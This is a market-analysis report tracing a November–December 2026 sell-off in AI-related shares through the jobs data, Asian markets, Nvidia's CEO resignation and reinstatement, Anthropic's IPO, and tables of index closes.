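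CoreWeave's 6.3% rise supports the same conclusion, because it came despite bad news for neoclouds like it. Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Adds 264 Points in Tech Rebound* mentions reports that Microsoft planned to use fewer of them.

AP also reported, in a story carried by AsiaOne, that power in Washington would still be split, because President Trump could veto attempts by a Democratic Congress to restrain the AI industry. That is a reasonable argument for owning AI shares, but investors had known it since Wednesday and still sold on Thursday, so it doesn't explain well why the shares rose when they did.

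### The October jobs report

An hour before trading began on Friday, the US government reported that employers had added 165,000 jobs in October. Economists had expected about 70,000, according to Yicai, or 59,000, according to Kiplinger. The unemployment rate fell from 4.2% to 4.1%, and the government raised its estimates of job gains for August and September by a combined 84,000.

Strong hiring made the prospect of a slowdown in data-centre construction less worrying. If investment in AI computing reached 3% of US output, as UBS had forecast, and developers postponed a tenth of it, output would be about 0.3% lower. An economy adding jobs quickly can absorb that loss more easily than one close to recession.

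But more jobs usually mean more spending and faster wage growth, which push up inflation. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, fights inflation by raising interest rates. After the report, futures prices implied a 78% chance of a quarter-point rise in December, up from 67% on Thursday. Thomas Feltmate of TD Economics told Yicai that the Fed no longer had a reason to leave rates unchanged. Higher rates would hurt indebted neoclouds most and make distant profits worth less today.

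The higher probability of a rate increase probably had little effect on Friday's share prices. An 11-percentage-point rise in the probability of a quarter-point increase adds about 0.03 percentage points to the expected interest rate, close to the 0.037-point rise in the two-year Treasury yield that day. Even the full quarter-point would cost a company with $10 billion of floating-rate debt only an extra $25 million a year. Fear about whether neoclouds could repay their debts mattered far more, and it eased on Friday.

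Bill Adams, an economist at Fifth Third Commercial Bank, thought the Fed might still leave rates unchanged in December "if the AI sell-off deepens". It did, yet by 4 December traders put the chance of a rate rise at about 95% because they expected the Fed to care more about inflation than about share prices. The government later cut the October jobs figure to 144,000 and reported that employers had shed 6,000 jobs in November, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

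### How Asia and London responded

Asian investors could first react to the US recovery on Monday 9 November. Taipei rose most, according to Kurtenbach's *Asian markets bounce back after a recovery for AI stocks* (2026), while Tokyo and Seoul recovered only part of Friday's losses. The Korea Times' *Seoul stocks move up late Monday morning on chip rebound* (2026) reported that the Kospi opened lower before Samsung and SK Hynix pulled it up. Baystreet.ca's *Asia Recovers Monday* gives the Nikkei's close.

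| Index | Friday 6 November | Monday 9 November | Share of Friday's loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiex | -4.51% | +5.6%, during trading | All of it |
| Nikkei 225 | -5.96% | +2.3%, at the close | 37% |
| Kospi | -6.02% | +1.7%, late morning | 26% |

Taiwan did better mainly because of TSMC, which also rose 5.6%. TSMC's shares in New York had gained more than 6% on Friday, so the price in Taipei was catching up. SK Hynix's US-traded shares had gained only a little over 2%, which gave investors in Seoul less reason to buy. The Taiex was still below the previous Wednesday's close, because it had also fallen on Thursday.

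In Seoul the rebound was mostly limited to Samsung and SK Hynix, which were up 2.97% and 4.15% by late morning. Together they make up about 46% of the Kospi and accounted for 1.6 percentage points of its 1.7% rise, so the other companies barely rose on average. Those companies had fallen about 4% on Friday. If they had fallen only because foreign funds needed cash quickly, one would expect a stronger rebound.

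The Nikkei had been up 3.4% in the morning but lost about a third of that gain by the close. Tokyo Electron and Advantest had risen more than 5%. SoftBank was down 2.9% because Chinese regulators had rejected its $5.4 billion purchase of a robotics business from the Swiss company ABB. Hong Kong, Shanghai and Sydney, which had avoided most of Friday's fall, moved by less than 0.5%.

The London market was still open when the US rebound began on Friday, so it had less catching up to do. The FTSE 100 ended the week above its level of 5 November.

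### Nvidia's troubles

US shares also rose that week. By Friday 13 November, the Nasdaq Composite had reached 25,136.27 and the S&P 500 7,561.67, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed* (2026). Each had recovered roughly three-fifths of its 5 November loss. The Nasdaq had recovered about three-quarters of its loss by Thursday's close before slipping on Friday. The VIX was down to 19.3, which suggests that investors were fairly calm.

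On Sunday 8 November, Nvidia said it was investigating reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted its chief executive, Jensen Huang. He resigned on Thursday 12 November, and the finance chief, Colette Kress, took over temporarily (Betz, *Nvidia shares sell off as CEO Jensen Huang resigns*, 2026). The shares had already fallen by as much as 10% on reports that the board was preparing to remove him (The Irish Times, *Nvidia board weighs Huang’s future as shares tumble*, 2026).

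Nvidia's shares had already dropped sharply when they opened at $151.00 that morning, but they recovered much of the loss within hours. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Rises 8.8% Despite Jensen Huang Resignation and Board Probe* (2026) measures the rise from that opening price to $164.34 in mid-afternoon, so its headline only seems to contradict the fall.

The wider market did not recover from the news as quickly. By Thursday 19 November the S&P 500 had fallen six days in a row, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026), so the run of losses began on the day Huang resigned. The Nasdaq closed at 23,879.20 and the S&P 500 at 7,175.83. The losses had erased the rebound, leaving both indexes below their closes of 5 November.

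### The second crash, on 20 November

On Friday 20 November the Nasdaq Composite fell another 5.28%, almost as much as on 5 November, and the S&P 500 fell 3.7%, according to KSL's *Nasdaq wipes out gains for the year*. That put the S&P 500 in a correction as well. Nvidia lost 14%, and CoreWeave dropped 12% to $39.46, below its March 2025 IPO price of $40.

The crashes on 5 and 20 November were about the same size, but the first was broader. All eleven sectors of the S&P 500 fell on 5 November. On 20 November technology shares plunged, but shares in healthcare and consumer staples, such as food and household goods, rose. Investors were selling AI shares that day, but many kept their money in the stock market.

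Fear of building restrictions had also become less important. AI shares kept falling that week even after Governor Abbott lifted his pause on Texas permits, though his successor could still impose a new one in January. Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, counts the midterm votes against data centres among the industry's problems but gives more space to Nvidia's leadership, tighter credit and doubts about whether AI spending could continue. Reuters had also reported that day that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, was examining Nvidia's accounting.

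In the same week, Nvidia reported very strong demand for its chips and raised its forecast for 2027 revenue. Its shares fell anyway, which suggests that investors doubted that customers could keep paying for so many chips, or that the company's figures could be trusted.

Some reports put Nvidia's loss for the month at 32%. The shares lost 9.7% between the closes of 3 and 6 November, and KSL gives a fall of 22.7% for the week to 20 November. Together those falls come to about 30%:

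- Value left of each $100: 100 × 0.903 × 0.773 = $69.80
- Value left after a 32% loss: $68.00

Nvidia must have fallen another 2.6% over the month's seven other trading days, including the day Huang resigned, for the loss to reach 32% by 20 November. That is plausible, so the figure looks about right for that date. The loss from the peak was much larger, at 47.5% since 6 October by Bomey's figures. If both numbers are right, the shares had already lost about 23% before November began.

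### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic, the AI company that develops Claude, went public that week in what Bomey calls the largest initial public offering ever. Some investors hoped the offering would revive confidence in AI, but the improvement lasted only one day.

| Date | Anthropic's share price | Compared with the $83 offer price |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November, high | $115.10 | +39% |
| 19 November, close | About $97 | +17% |
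| 20 November, close | $88.91 | +7% |

The first day's closing price is calculated from the 8.5% fall that Bomey reports for the second day. KSL gives a slightly lower close for 20 November, $88.30, but by either figure people who had bought at the offer price still had a profit. Anyone who had bought at the high had lost 23% in little more than a day.

By the morning of 25 November the shares were trading well below $83, according to Business Standard. That price was from before the New York opening, when few people trade, but CNA's *Nvidia, Anthropic end sharply lower as AI selloff resumes* (2026) reported that the shares had also ended sharply lower the day before.

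The offering may have hurt other AI shares in two ways. Investors might have sold some of their Nvidia or AMD shares to buy Anthropic's. The quick fall also showed that demand for AI shares was weaker than the record offering had suggested. Mark Hackett of Nationwide, an insurance and investment company, favoured the second explanation and called the debut a turning point in sentiment. But the debut cannot have started the decline, because the S&P 500 had already fallen for five days when Anthropic's shares began trading.

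### Recovery and relapse

On Monday 23 November Nvidia unexpectedly reinstated Huang, and AI shares jumped. Sorace (2026) reported in *Trump backs Jensen Huang return to Nvidia as tech stocks slump* that President Trump had wanted the company to rehire him. But Nvidia fell 6% on Tuesday, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes AI servers, fell 16.3% after raising its revenue forecast. Ipek Ozkardeskaya, an analyst at Swissquote Bank, said investors were so worried about the cost of building AI that good earnings "no longer lift sentiment".

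The S&P 500 fell as much as 3.2% on Wednesday 25 November but closed only 0.3% lower (ABC News, *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026*, 2026). On Friday 27 November, after the Thanksgiving holiday, the Nasdaq rose 2.31%, helped by the memory maker Micron and by Dell (The Korea Times, *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week*, 2026). It was Wall Street's best week in more than a year (Troise, *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week*, 2026).

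Asia followed again on Monday 30 November, when share prices in Seoul jumped 6% (Gosenheimer, 2026, *MÄRKTE ASIEN/Erholungsrally geht weiter*). US shares rose that day too, but the Nasdaq still ended November about 4% lower.

The recovery continued into December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). On Tuesday 1 December, four weeks after the election, AMD gained 8.4% after the robotaxi company Waymo chose its processors. Bloom Energy rose more than 18% on reports that SpaceX would use its fuel cells to power a data centre in Texas, the state whose politics had frightened investors most.

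Nvidia fell more than 3% on Wednesday as members of Congress pressed Huang for more answers and investors moved money into healthcare (Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026)). On Friday 4 December it fell another 7.81%, after the news site Semafor reported that the company would probably miss the SEC deadline for its quarterly report. According to Xinhua and The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026), senators had questioned Huang the day before about the suspected diversion of Nvidia's chips to China and about his affair with a woman whom US officials accuse of having ties to Chinese intelligence.

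The other bad news on 4 December was a Wall Street Journal report that revenue at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, nearly 20% below its target. According to Xinhua, the figure had hardly changed in two months. OpenAI's spending supports many other companies, so a revenue shortfall threatens their sales too. AMD lost 8.02% and Broadcom 7.82%, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026), and Oracle fell to its lowest price in more than three years. In Tokyo, SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, went from a gain of 15% to a loss of 7% within the day.

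The S&P 500 lost 1.47% although more of its members rose than fell, as Newsday's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reported an hour before the close. On 6 November the index had risen while most of its members fell. On both days a few AI companies determined the index's direction.

The table gives closing levels for the month. The 20 November figures are the 25 November closes minus that week's gains, as reported by ABC News.

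| Close | Nasdaq Composite | Change since 5 November | S&P 500 | Change since 5 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November | 24,315.00 | | 7,353.73 | |
| 6 November | 24,579.42 | +1.1% | 7,376.86 | +0.3% |
| 13 November | 25,136.27 | +3.4% | 7,561.67 | +2.8% |
| 20 November | 22,617.73 | -7.0% | 6,910.39 | -6.0% |
| 27 November | 24,129.50 | -0.8% | 7,298.34 | -0.8% |
| 1 December | 24,800.05 | +2.0% | 7,404.20 | +0.7% |
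| 4 December | 24,186.78 | -0.5% | 7,297.07 | -0.8% |

On 20 November, David Kelly, chief global strategist at JPMorgan Asset Management, compared the sell-off to a mild cold that should pass "in a week or two". Two weeks later, the Nasdaq was 6.9% above its close that day but still 12.4% below its October record, slightly further below it than at the close on 5 November.
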